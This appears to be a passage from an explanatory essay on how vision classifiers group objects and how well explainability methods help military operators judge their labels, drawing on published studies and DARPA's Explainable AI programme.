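A network's mistakes indicate which classes it treats as similar. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, counted how often networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes confused each pair of classes. More than 98% of the mistakes were between classes in the same broad group, either natural objects (such as plants and animals) or artefacts (such as vehicles and devices). If the groups were equal in size and mistakes were random, about half would have been between groups. The training labels did not identify these groups. The networks' early layers could separate the groups after little training, while the later layers took much longer to separate individual classes.

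This is reassuring for anyone worried that a network will mistake a tank for a tree. But artefacts include both military and civilian objects. Labelling a lorry carrying pipes a "missile launcher" may look like a minor mistake on a chart of visual similarity, yet it may be among the worst an operator can pass on. A unit could ask its developers for the same kind of count for its own classifier, with the serious confusions marked.

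### Similarity depends on which properties count

The physicist Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling" theorem shows that how similar two objects are depends on which properties we count and how we weight them. The inflatable tank is therefore not just an unlucky exception in a network that otherwise groups objects that are "really" similar. For example, given a tank, an inflatable tank, a missile launcher and a milk lorry, we can treat every possible set of these objects as a property that its members share. Each object can be in or out of a set, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sets, including the empty set and the set of all four.

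The tank and the inflatable are together in exactly four of these sets: the two alone, the two with the launcher, the two with the milk lorry, and all four objects. The tank and the milk lorry are also together in exactly four, and so is every other pair. For n objects, the number is

$$2^{\,n-2}$$

because once a set contains the chosen pair, each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out. If every property counts equally, a tank is no more like another tank than it is like a milk lorry. The name comes from the corresponding conclusion that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

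Similarity depends on counting some properties more than others. Only the tank and the inflatable have a tank's outline, only the tank and the launcher carry a working weapon, and everything except the inflatable drives under its own power. If only outline counts, the tank's closest match is the inflatable. If all three properties count equally, its closest match is the launcher, which shares two of them with the tank, while the inflatable and the milk lorry share one each.

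The theorem shows that someone or something has to set the weights of the properties. It doesn't show that similarity is arbitrary, because most of the 16 properties have no natural description, and no person or network would give them all the same weight. In a network, training sets the weights by rewarding whatever separates the classes on the label list. An operator sets them according to the mission, and may set them differently the next day. Salay and Czarnecki's review of the psychology lists four theories of how people judge similarity: by distance in a mental space, by counting shared features, by matching relations between parts as well as features, or by the effort needed to turn one image into another. Each theory leaves open which distances, features, relations or changes matter.

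### Odd-one-out judgements

Researchers compare how people and machines judge similarity by showing three images and asking which is the odd one out. Choosing one also identifies the other two as the most similar pair. A network that only classifies can't follow this instruction, so researchers compute its answer from its representations of the images. For each pair of images, they multiply the matching entries of the two representations and add up the results to get the pair's similarity. The image outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out.

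Suppose each representation has two entries, one for a tank-like outline and one for signs of a working vehicle, such as fresh tracks. The tank is (3, 3), the inflatable is (3, 0) and the missile launcher is (1, 3). The tank and the launcher, for example, have a similarity of 3×1 + 3×3 = 12. The last column shows the result if signs of a working vehicle count half as much.

| Pair | Both entries count fully | Working-vehicle signs count half |
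|---|---|---|
| Tank and inflatable | 9 + 0 = 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| Tank and launcher | 3 + 9 = 12 | 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 |
| Inflatable and launcher | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Odd one out | Inflatable | Launcher |

Both columns use the same three descriptions and differ only in the weight. An operator looking for things that can shoot would want the first answer, while a quartermaster counting tank-shaped decoys might want the second. Applying softmax to the three similarities also gives a measure of doubt. In the last column, pairing the tank with the inflatable gets 0.82 and pairing it with the launcher gets 0.18, so the choice is fairly clear but not certain.

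Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used this method to compare people with VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They took 4.7 million human judgements about photographs of 1,854 everyday objects and computed the network's answers for 20 million triplets of photographs of the same objects. They then looked for a short list of properties that would reproduce each set of choices. It took 68 properties to reproduce the human choices and 70 to reproduce the network's.

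Two raters classed each property as mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Semantic properties dominated the human list. The network's properties tended to be visual or mixed, as did those of four other networks, though the tendency was weaker in CLIP, which was trained with captions. The raters came from the researchers' own laboratory, but a separate check with a program trained only on text found a similar pattern.

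Overall, the human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55, so either set accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. The closest pair of properties had a correlation of 0.80. Even close matches could mislead, as with a network property that looked like "animal" but was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh. Heat maps and computer-generated images had suggested that the network's properties matched their names, and only the direct comparison with people revealed the discrepancy. Mahner and colleagues also found many triplets where people and the network chose the same odd one out using different properties. An operator who agrees with a label therefore can't infer that the network relied on the same properties as the operator.

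A reasonable objection to the comparison is that people who have time to compare three objects may well think about what the objects are for, while recognising a single object quickly may rely more on appearance. Mahner and colleagues accept that this is an open question. Their result is about how people organise objects, which is still relevant to an operator deciding what to do about an object.

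### Training a network on human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the difference in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They first adjusted a large vision model's representations with a single table of weights, so that its odd-one-out choices came closer to people's. On new sets of three images (triplets), this "teacher" matched the human choice 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and about 67% was the most they could expect because people often disagree with each other. They then used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into broad groups and to pick the odd one out in many new triplets, each with two images from one group and one from another. Finally, they trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's choices.

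To test the results, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people on image triplets at three levels. Some triplets compared very different things, some compared things within one category, and some had two images from one class and a third from outside it. The table gives the preprint's ranges for how often networks matched the majority human choice.

| Type of triplet | One person matching the majority of the others | Networks before | Networks after |
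|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 61.9% | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% |
| Within one category | 65.9% | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% |
| Class boundary | 89.2% | 70.4% to 93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

Before the extra training, networks were good at class boundaries, but the worst one barely beat guessing on comparisons between broadly different things. One network, for instance, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, probably because of their texture, colour or background. This is consistent with the 2017 study, which found few mistakes between natural objects and artefacts, because a network can keep its classes apart without arranging them sensibly. After training, the networks matched the majority choice on the broad comparisons more often than a typical person did, which is possible because the majority choice averages out individual quirks.

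The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. People take longer over difficult triplets, and on the broad comparisons the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The more human-like organisation improved accuracy too, so it is useful for more than explanation. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong, and all the networks improved when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, such as other breeds of dog.

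However, Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their models ignore the context of a similarity judgement, that these judgements may differ between people and cultures, and that human judgement is itself flawed. The first limitation matters most in command and control, where the operator's task determines whether an inflatable tank counts as similar to a real one. The participants judged everyday objects with no task in mind.

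### Whether human words fit what networks learn

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing human words are unsuited to describing AI systems. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so that each has some concepts the other lacks. If an engineer finds something in a network that responds to positive reviews and calls it "sentiment", the familiar word encourages people to assume that it behaves like human sentiment. A new word would remind them that it probably doesn't. They want new words to be specific enough to be informative, general enough to use often, and close enough to what the learner already understands to be learned.

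Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts, but these learners were world-class experts in the same game and had far more time than an operator has for each label.

Mahner and colleagues' results support the warning that familiar words can mislead. "Animal" was a natural but misleading name for the property that also covered cages and mesh. But the results don't show that existing vocabulary is inadequate, because "some animals, plus cages and mesh" describes the property fairly well in ordinary English. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may always be possible. They argue that long descriptions are awkward to use and combine, which is a weaker claim than the title of their paper.

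*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* broke down the representations of 162 vision models into properties and measured how many other models shared each one. The widely shared properties were the easiest for people to interpret. The more widely shared half of each model's properties predicted human odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Ordinary words therefore seem to describe what networks have in common better than what is peculiar to one of them. But 42% is not much better than guessing, and a property that people can name may have exceptions they don't notice.

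New words are also harder to use with classifiers. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated theirs on language models, where a user can put the new word in a request to change the length or variety of the answers. Most image classifiers can't take such requests, so an operator could use a new word only to describe the network. And because a retrained network may have different features, an operator might learn a word for something that the next version no longer contains. In a modest version of the proposal that avoids this problem, a unit could use "tank-labeled" for whatever the classifier marks as a tank and reserve "tank" for an object that a person has confirmed. That wouldn't explain the network's concept, but it would keep people from mistaking the label for a confirmed fact as reports pass from one desk to the next.

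### Whether networks are converging

The gap in vocabulary may close without any new words if better networks come to represent the world as people do. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. They reasoned that images and text both come from the same world, so networks that model either one well should find the same structure. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* gives the hypothesis some support. Among more than 200,000 properties from networks of varied design, those that recurred across many networks best matched activity in the human brain.

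The evidence for convergence depends on how researchers measure it. A local measure is the fraction of each image's nearest neighbours that two networks share. If they share three of a photograph's five nearest neighbours, the measure is 0.6 for that photograph. A global measure compares the similarities between all pairs of images, including images of very different things.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304, so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the data to remove any real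 correspondence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after they corrected for the effect, the tendency for larger networks to be more alike mostly disappeared on global measures but remained on local ones. Larger networks were more alike in which images they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them.

Researchers still disagree about convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that correcting the best match across layers can remove a real global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that similarity measures are inconsistent with one another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on one global measure, while trained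 ones scored 0.612. A high score on that measure can therefore come from shared design, before any learning. "Overwhelming" looks too strong a description of the evidence for anything beyond agreement about neighbours.

Even complete convergence between networks wouldn't show that they had learned the right categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that agreement among models doesn't establish that they represent a single underlying reality. For example, two networks could agree perfectly because both place the inflatable beside real tanks. Convergence would also make a second network less useful as an independent check.

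Hewitt and colleagues expect machine concepts to keep differing from human ones, because adversarial examples are likely to remain and machines that outperform people will use concepts that people lack. The second reason is plausible for chess but less so for spotting vehicles, where designers train the network on human labels. The greater difficulty for an operator is usually that the label list lacks a category the operator needs, and it would still be missing if the network's concepts matched human ones or the network outperformed people.

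### What an operator would gain from closer alignment

A better-aligned classifier would probably make errors that are easier to understand, such as confusing two kinds of armoured vehicle rather than mistaking a tank for scrub. Its confidence would more often be low on images that people also find difficult, which would help a unit decide which labels to check. If the gains on everyday photographs carry over to military images, it would also work better in unfamiliar conditions.

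Errors that are easier to understand may also be harder to catch, because a network that organises objects as people do may make the same mistakes as people. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy, which doesn't show whether someone checking the labels would catch more or fewer errors. A developer who aligns a military classifier with human judgements should therefore measure the accuracy of the operator and classifier together, as well as that of the classifier alone.

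Alignment also can't supply evidence that the image lacks. In the worked triplet, the inflatable differed from the tank because it had left no tracks. If the enemy rolls a set of tracks into the ground behind the inflatable, its representation may become (3, 3), the same as the tank's. No choice of weights can then separate the two, and an analyst looking at the same picture would be fooled as well. Earlier pictures might show that the object never moves. An analyst may need reports from sources other than cameras to tell whether the tank belongs to the enemy and whether its crew is trying to surrender.

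## Methods that show people what a network responds to

Researchers have developed several methods that try to show which part of an image led a network to its label. An operator who could see this might notice that the label "tank" came from churned mud, and reject it. Engineers can apply these methods for weeks before a classifier enters service, using thousands of labeled images and changing the inputs as they like, but an operator has one image, no correct label to check against, and often less than a minute.

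DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted to help operators as well as engineers, and began its four-year Explainable AI programme in 2017. In April 2018, C4ISRNET reported DARPA official Fred Kennedy's complaint that networks pick out features that have very little to do with how people identify things. He argued that operators would come to trust systems that could explain themselves. In a retrospective on the programme, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) describe its intended users, including an intelligence analyst who needs to know why software recommended some activity for further investigation, and an operator who needs to know how an autonomous system makes decisions in order to use it properly on future missions.

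In the programme, eleven research teams worked on explainable models, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. The programme's goal was for users to trust AI systems "appropriately", so an explanation that makes operators accept more of a classifier's labels helps only if the extra labels are right.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a label. Grad-CAM, a common method for convolutional networks, uses the outputs of the last convolutional layer, where each filter has a grid of outputs, one for each region of the image. The program works backwards from the raw score for a class, much as in training, to find how much the score would change if each output rose slightly. It averages these values over the grid to give each filter a single weight. The heat in each region is the weighted sum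 of the filters' outputs there, with negative totals set to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad \text{heat}_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Here s is the raw score, A^k_ij is the output of filter k in region i, j, N is the number of regions and α_k is the filter's weight. Suppose three filters respond to hulls, wakes and fishing nets, and their weights for "fast attack craft" are 0.5, 1 and −2:

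| Region | Hull filter | Wake filter | Net filter | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Water behind the boat | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Deck | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, shown as 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The officer sees a bright patch on the wake and a fainter one on the bow. This map is useful because a label that depends mainly on a wake is worth checking. But the nets on the deck, which are the best evidence that this is a fishing boat, aren't highlighted. A second map for "fishing boat" might show them, if the display offers one and the officer has time to compare the two.

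The map also shows only where the network responded. A bright patch over a turret looks the same whether the network used the turret's outline, its paint or a faint pattern that people can't see. The patches are also coarse because, in a ResNet-50 with an image 224 pixels wide, the last grid is 7 by 7 and each region spans about 32 pixels. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to fit the picture, so the result can look far more precise than it is.

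Another method, RISE, needs no access to the network's weights, so a unit could use it on software it had bought. It hides random parts of the image many times, runs the network each time, and maps the average score for a label when each pixel is visible. If the score for "tank" averages 0.8 when one pixel is visible and 0.4 when a nearby pixel is visible, the first pixel is brighter on the map. Turek's *Explainable AI*, a 2019 set of DARPA slides, shows the method on a satellite picture that a network scored 63% "solar farm" and 23% "shopping mall", with a separate map for each label. An analyst could compare the two maps to see which parts of the picture supported each label. However, RISE has to run the network many times for each picture, and images with parts hidden are unlike ordinary training data, so the scores may partly reflect the hiding itself.

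A heat map can look convincing and still have little to do with what the network learned. A program that only traced sharp edges would often highlight a tank, because the tank has more edges than the field around it. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks. Engineers replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. They can also train a network on images with shuffled labels and compare its maps with the original network's. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the original network learned. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) notes that several methods fail basic checks of this kind. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong thing.

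### Whether heat maps help people catch errors

Kim and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people tell right labels from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with an explanation of the network's label and judged whether the label was right. The photographs showed either birds of 200 species or everyday objects. The researchers hid the names of the classes, so participants had to use the explanation instead of what they already knew. The table covers Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and displays it as a heat map.

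| Heat map and photographs | Right labels that people judged right | Wrong labels that people judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

If a unit's classifier gets 90 of 100 labels right and its operator judges like the participants in the top row, the operator would accept about 65 of the right labels and 7 of the wrong ones. The operator would reject about 25 right labels to remove 3 wrong ones, and the share of right labels would rise only from 90% before checking to 90.7% among those accepted.

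In a harder task, participants saw four heat maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and chose the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's label was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which class the network had chosen, participants identified it 53.6% of the time even when its label was wrong. The map for the network's own choice therefore seems to have stood out, which would lead people towards the network's errors.

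These participants weren't bird experts, whereas real operators would know the class names and often the equipment. An experienced analyst might be much better at noticing when a heat map highlights the wrong place. But Kim and colleagues found that showing class names slightly lowered accuracy on everyday objects. They suggest that people who knew the name may have favoured maps that covered the object neatly, and neat coverage isn't a good sign that the label is correct. Engineers sometimes rate heat maps by the same standard, and these ratings barely correlated with participants' confidence in the labels.

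### Testing a concept that an engineer has named

A concept activation vector helps with the question a heat map leaves open, which is what property the network used. The engineer chooses a concept, such as "gun barrel", and trains a probe on one layer's outputs to tell images with barrels from images without. The probe's weights give a direction, v, that points towards the images with barrels. The engineer then calculates how the raw score for a class changes when the layer's outputs move a tiny distance in that direction:

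$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\frac{h(f(x)+\varepsilon v)-h(f(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

Here f(x) is the layer's outputs for image x, and h is the part of the network that turns those outputs into the score. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each output. If v is (0.6, 0.8), and the "tank" score rises by 2 for each unit of the first output and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, S is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the outputs slightly towards "barrel" therefore raises the "tank" score for this image. The engineer repeats the calculation for many tank images and reports the share with a positive S as the concept's score, which is 0.8 if 80 in 100 are positive.

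Because the share counts only signs, 80 tiny increases give the same 0.8 as 80 large ones. In the final representation, the class score is a weighted sum, so S is the same for every image and the share can only be 0 or 1. Engineers can see differences between images only by testing earlier layers.

As with any probe, the choice of example images can make the result misleading, because the direction may represent desert ground instead of barrels. It helps to collect several sets of examples from different places, and to compute directions from randomly chosen images for comparison, since a real concept should give more consistent results than random images.

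Engineers can use the calculation before deployment to test a suspicion, such as whether a radar classifier responds to wet vegetation. An operator couldn't do any of this during a mission.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Engineers often don't know which shortcut to suspect a network of using. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanations in this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They deliberately trained networks on images that contained a shortcut. For some networks, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in the youngest age group. For others, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the tag to other X-rays and counted how often the label changed to "youngest". A network counted as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as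 normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut they tested.

The researchers compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match, and two random images score well below 0.1. The table gives the results for the simplest kind of map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's score.

| Images | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
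|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network ignored it as when it relied on it, and on the dog pictures they highlighted it slightly more. An engineer who saw a bright tag could easily have rejected a sound network. If none of the test images contained a tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. They also did not reliably reveal the blurred background, which has no obvious shape to highlight. Concept activation was less prone to false alarms, and it detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it detected the blur poorly even then.

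Adebayo and colleagues also gave networks for recognising dog breeds to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for the faulty networks:

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
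|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty network. The explanations still had some value for the others, whose median rating of 3 was more cautious than the 4 from people who saw only labels. But some of this caution was general, since people who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a 3 and so didn't distinguish it from the faulty one.

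*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how widely this conclusion applies and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts effectively. It proposes a measure for comparing how well all kinds of explanation do this. Even if a shortcut changes a network's explanations, an engineer who has only the faulty network has no explanations from a sound one to compare them with, and still has to notice the problem. A test in new conditions, like Shaya's on unfamiliar terrain, avoids this difficulty because accuracy falls even if nobody has guessed the cause.

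### Networks built around named concepts

Engineers can also design a network whose explanation is part of the calculation. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts, such as "gun barrel" and "tracks", and then computes the label from those scores alone. This could suit an operator better than a heat map because the operator can correct the scores. If the screen shows "gun barrel: 0.9" but the operator can see that the object is a drainpipe, they can set the score to 0 and the program recalculates the label.

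The benefit depends on each score carrying only the information its name suggests. Suppose a model has to separate military from civilian lorries and its only concept is "canvas cover", which both kinds have. In training, the first part of the network may learn to give covered lorries 0.95 when the background looks like a military base and 0.85 when it looks like a town. The second part multiplies the score by 20 and subtracts 18, which gives 1 for the base and −1 for the town, and labels the lorry "military" if the result is positive. To an operator, both scores mean "this lorry has a canvas cover", but the label depends on the background, which the first part has encoded in the small difference between them.

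Engineers can block this leak by rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 before the second step. Accuracy may then fall, because the canvas cover could never distinguish the lorries. If the list of concepts is long, information can still leak through which ones the network marks as present. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis by Margeloiu and colleagues, who found that the concepts such models learned didn't correspond to real ones.

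*Human-Understandable Decision Making for Visual Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2021) describes a related model that divides an image into parts, makes a prediction from each part and combines the predictions using weights. Making the network easier to explain didn't reduce accuracy. The model labeled facial expressions correctly 73.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the best standard network tested. The parts mattered to the result, since removing the four with the most weight cut accuracy to 17.5%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven expressions.

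The evidence that people found the weights sensible is weaker. Zhou and colleagues had thirty people rank the parts of 60 faces by importance, and 78% of their top four were also in the model's top four. But there were only six parts, so four chosen at random would match 67% on average. The training also included a penalty that pulled the weights towards equality, so they partly reflect the designers' choice. Agreement with the model also doesn't show whether people would catch its mistakes.

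Another design compares regions of a new image with "prototypes", which are patches of training images that the network treats as typical of a class. The operator can then check whether the two patches look alike. In tests by Kim and colleagues, people's similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with those of one such network, ProtoTree. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that these tests asked for overly fine ratings and hid the networks' own similarity values, which may have made the prototypes look less useful than they are. The full explanations were also too complex for participants to use. Another network, ProtoPNet, explained a single label with ten prototypes, their source images, heat maps, similarity scores and weights, so Kim and colleagues had to simplify its explanations before the test. An operator with a minute to decide would need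 an even simpler version.

### Images that excite a unit

Engineers can also see what a single unit responds to, without starting from a particular label, by generating an image that makes the unit's output as large as possible. They start with noise or a photograph, calculate how each pixel affects the output, change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeat. For example, the edge filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 0 for three grey pixels of brightness 0.5. A step of 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which raises the output to 0.2. After five steps they are 0, 0.5 and 1, a clear edge from dark to light.

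In a deep network, the same procedure tends to produce fine patterns like those in adversarial examples. Engineers suppress these patterns by shifting and rotating the image during the procedure and by penalizing unnatural images. The result is easier to look at, but it depends on the engineers' settings as well as on the unit.

In *Towards Explainability of UAV-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification*, Dolph, Tran and Allen describe a good use for this method at NASA. If a network has seen aircraft only on runways, a picture generated to excite the class "airplane" may contain pieces of runway. An engineer could then add pictures of aircraft in flight to the training data. Unlike a concept activation vector, this method doesn't require the engineer to think of runways first.

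The same work also shows how easily people can read too much into a picture. Dolph and colleagues ran a network that draws an outline around each object, and suggested that an operator might trust a label if the outline fits the shape of a person. In another of their drone images, the network labeled a shadow as a person, and they thought this was because the shadow resembled a head in profile. The outline would have encouraged an operator to accept the mistake. The same network labeled a trailer as a truck, and they suggested this was because both are boxy. That explanation is plausible, but only a test that changes the shape could confirm it.

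Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much such images help people. They drew 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 online participants. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that excited it strongly and nine that excited it very little. These were either generated or real photographs. The participant then chose which of two new photographs excited the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

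With real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time. For every network, they did worse with generated images. The two new photographs were the ones that excited the unit most and least in the whole set, which made the task as easy as possible. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs. Performance fell sharply, and with generated images it was close to guessing. This is a serious limitation for engineers, because a typical image from the field won't excite a unit to its maximum, and knowing what the extremes look like may not help explain it.

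Zimmermann and colleagues had thought that larger networks might be easier to understand, since they could have a separate unit for each feature. None of the networks was easier to understand than the oldest, GoogLeNet (the InceptionV1 discussed earlier), and the newest designs were slightly harder. The largest network had only 89 million weights, small by current standards, and the study tested single units, so the result might differ for other directions. The study does show that a more accurate classifier isn't automatically easier to inspect.

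### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders search for directions as well as single units, and nobody has to name the concepts in advance. The program converts a layer's outputs, z, into a long list of strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds z from the list. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt version plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert z-\hat{z}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

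Here ẑ is the rebuilt version, the f's are the strengths, which can't be negative, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier example of three features sharing two units, a barrel and a crane at strength 1 rebuild the outputs (0.5, 0.87) perfectly, but so do both at strength 2 with a sail at strength 1. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the short list and 0.5 for the long one, so training favors the short one.

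The penalty can also lead to misleading features. If the list has a spare entry, the program can give the direction (0.5, 0.87) its own entry, meaning "barrel and crane together", at a penalty of only 0.1. Training favours a single entry for things that often occur together, so a tank's barrel, turret and tracks may end up as one entry that means little more than "tank". That entry wouldn't tell an engineer which part the network used. The penalty also makes strengths too low. For a barrel alone, with outputs of (1, 0), the loss is smallest at a strength of 0.95 instead of 1.

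Engineers can check how much the list leaves out by feeding the rebuilt outputs into the rest of the network. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the list is missing information that the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues showed in an experiment with artificial data that a good result on this check doesn't mean the entries are the right ones.

Searching without naming concepts in advance can still find things nobody would have thought to test, such as the "Elsewhere" detectors in the vision model DINO, but checking the results takes a lot of work. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the 32,000 directions extracted from DINO would cost about $114,000, and a retrained network would need a new test. A major military programme could afford this, but engineers would have to do the work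 before deployment.

### Explanations in words

Models that process both images and text can offer an explanation in a sentence, which is quicker to read than a heat map. If an operator asks why a picture was labelled a tank, such a model might answer that the picture shows a turret, a long barrel and tracks. How much this answer reveals depends on which program chose the label. If a separate classifier chose it, the language model can describe only what is in the picture or what tanks usually look like, not how the classifier reached its decision. A language model that summarises Maven's detections without seeing the images has even less information to work from.

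A label and its explanation are more closely connected when the same model produces both. But training a model to write plausible sentences doesn't ensure that they describe its own calculations. After the label "tank", "it has a long barrel" is a likely continuation, whatever led to the label. In DARPA's programme, researchers at Berkeley tried to strengthen the connection in a self-driving car. Turek's slides show a text generator that uses a map of the driving network's visual attention, along with the speed and course it set. This ties the words to part of the network's computation, although the generator can still misdescribe what was in the areas marked on the map.

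Engineers can test written explanations by editing images. Suppose a model's explanation for each of 100 pictures is "because of the gun barrel". When the engineers paint out the barrel, the label changes in 30 pictures. When they instead paint out a patch of the same size elsewhere, it changes in 10. The barrel itself therefore made the difference in only about 20 pictures, though it appeared in all 100 explanations. Engineers can also add a shortcut that they know changes the label and count how often the explanation mentions it. An operator doesn't have time to run either test, so a fluent explanation on the screen shouldn't count as additional evidence for the label.

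### Whether explanations make people and AI more accurate together

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a problem with much of the earlier evidence in favour of explanations. In the studies it reviewed, people did better with an explained recommendation than on their own, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so those people could have improved just by copying the AI more often.

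Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that copying the AI wouldn't be enough. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave written reasons for an answer to a logic question.

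People and AI together were more accurate than either alone on every task, but explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which often helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. A pilot study with beer reviews suggests one reason. Highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer could lead people to stop reading before a negative ending, much as a Grad-CAM map for "fast attack craft" hides the fishing nets. Highlighting the evidence for both answers made people less likely to over-rely on the AI but didn't improve overall accuracy.

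These were text tasks with no danger and no enemy, so the size of the effect may not be the same for military images. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in tests with pictures, which makes it more credible. This pattern supports having a display show a calibrated confidence score first, and adding an explanation only if a trial shows that it helps operators reject more wrong labels.

### What DARPA's programme found

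The teams in DARPA's programme ran user studies with about 12,700 participants, of whom 10,800 took part without supervision, for example online. The early results were mixed. According to Turek's 2019 slides, users preferred explanations, trusted the system appropriately, and sometimes predicted its behaviour better, but incorrect explanations made these results worse.

Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021, lists among the main findings that explanations are more helpful when an AI is incorrect, and particularly valuable for unusual cases. This appears to conflict with both Kim's and Bansal's results. The programme covered many kinds of task and explanation, so some explanations may well have helped people notice mistakes. But the slides give no figures for this finding, so it is weak support for putting explanations on an operator's screen. They also list two conditions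 that matter in command and control: the task has to be hard enough for the explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.

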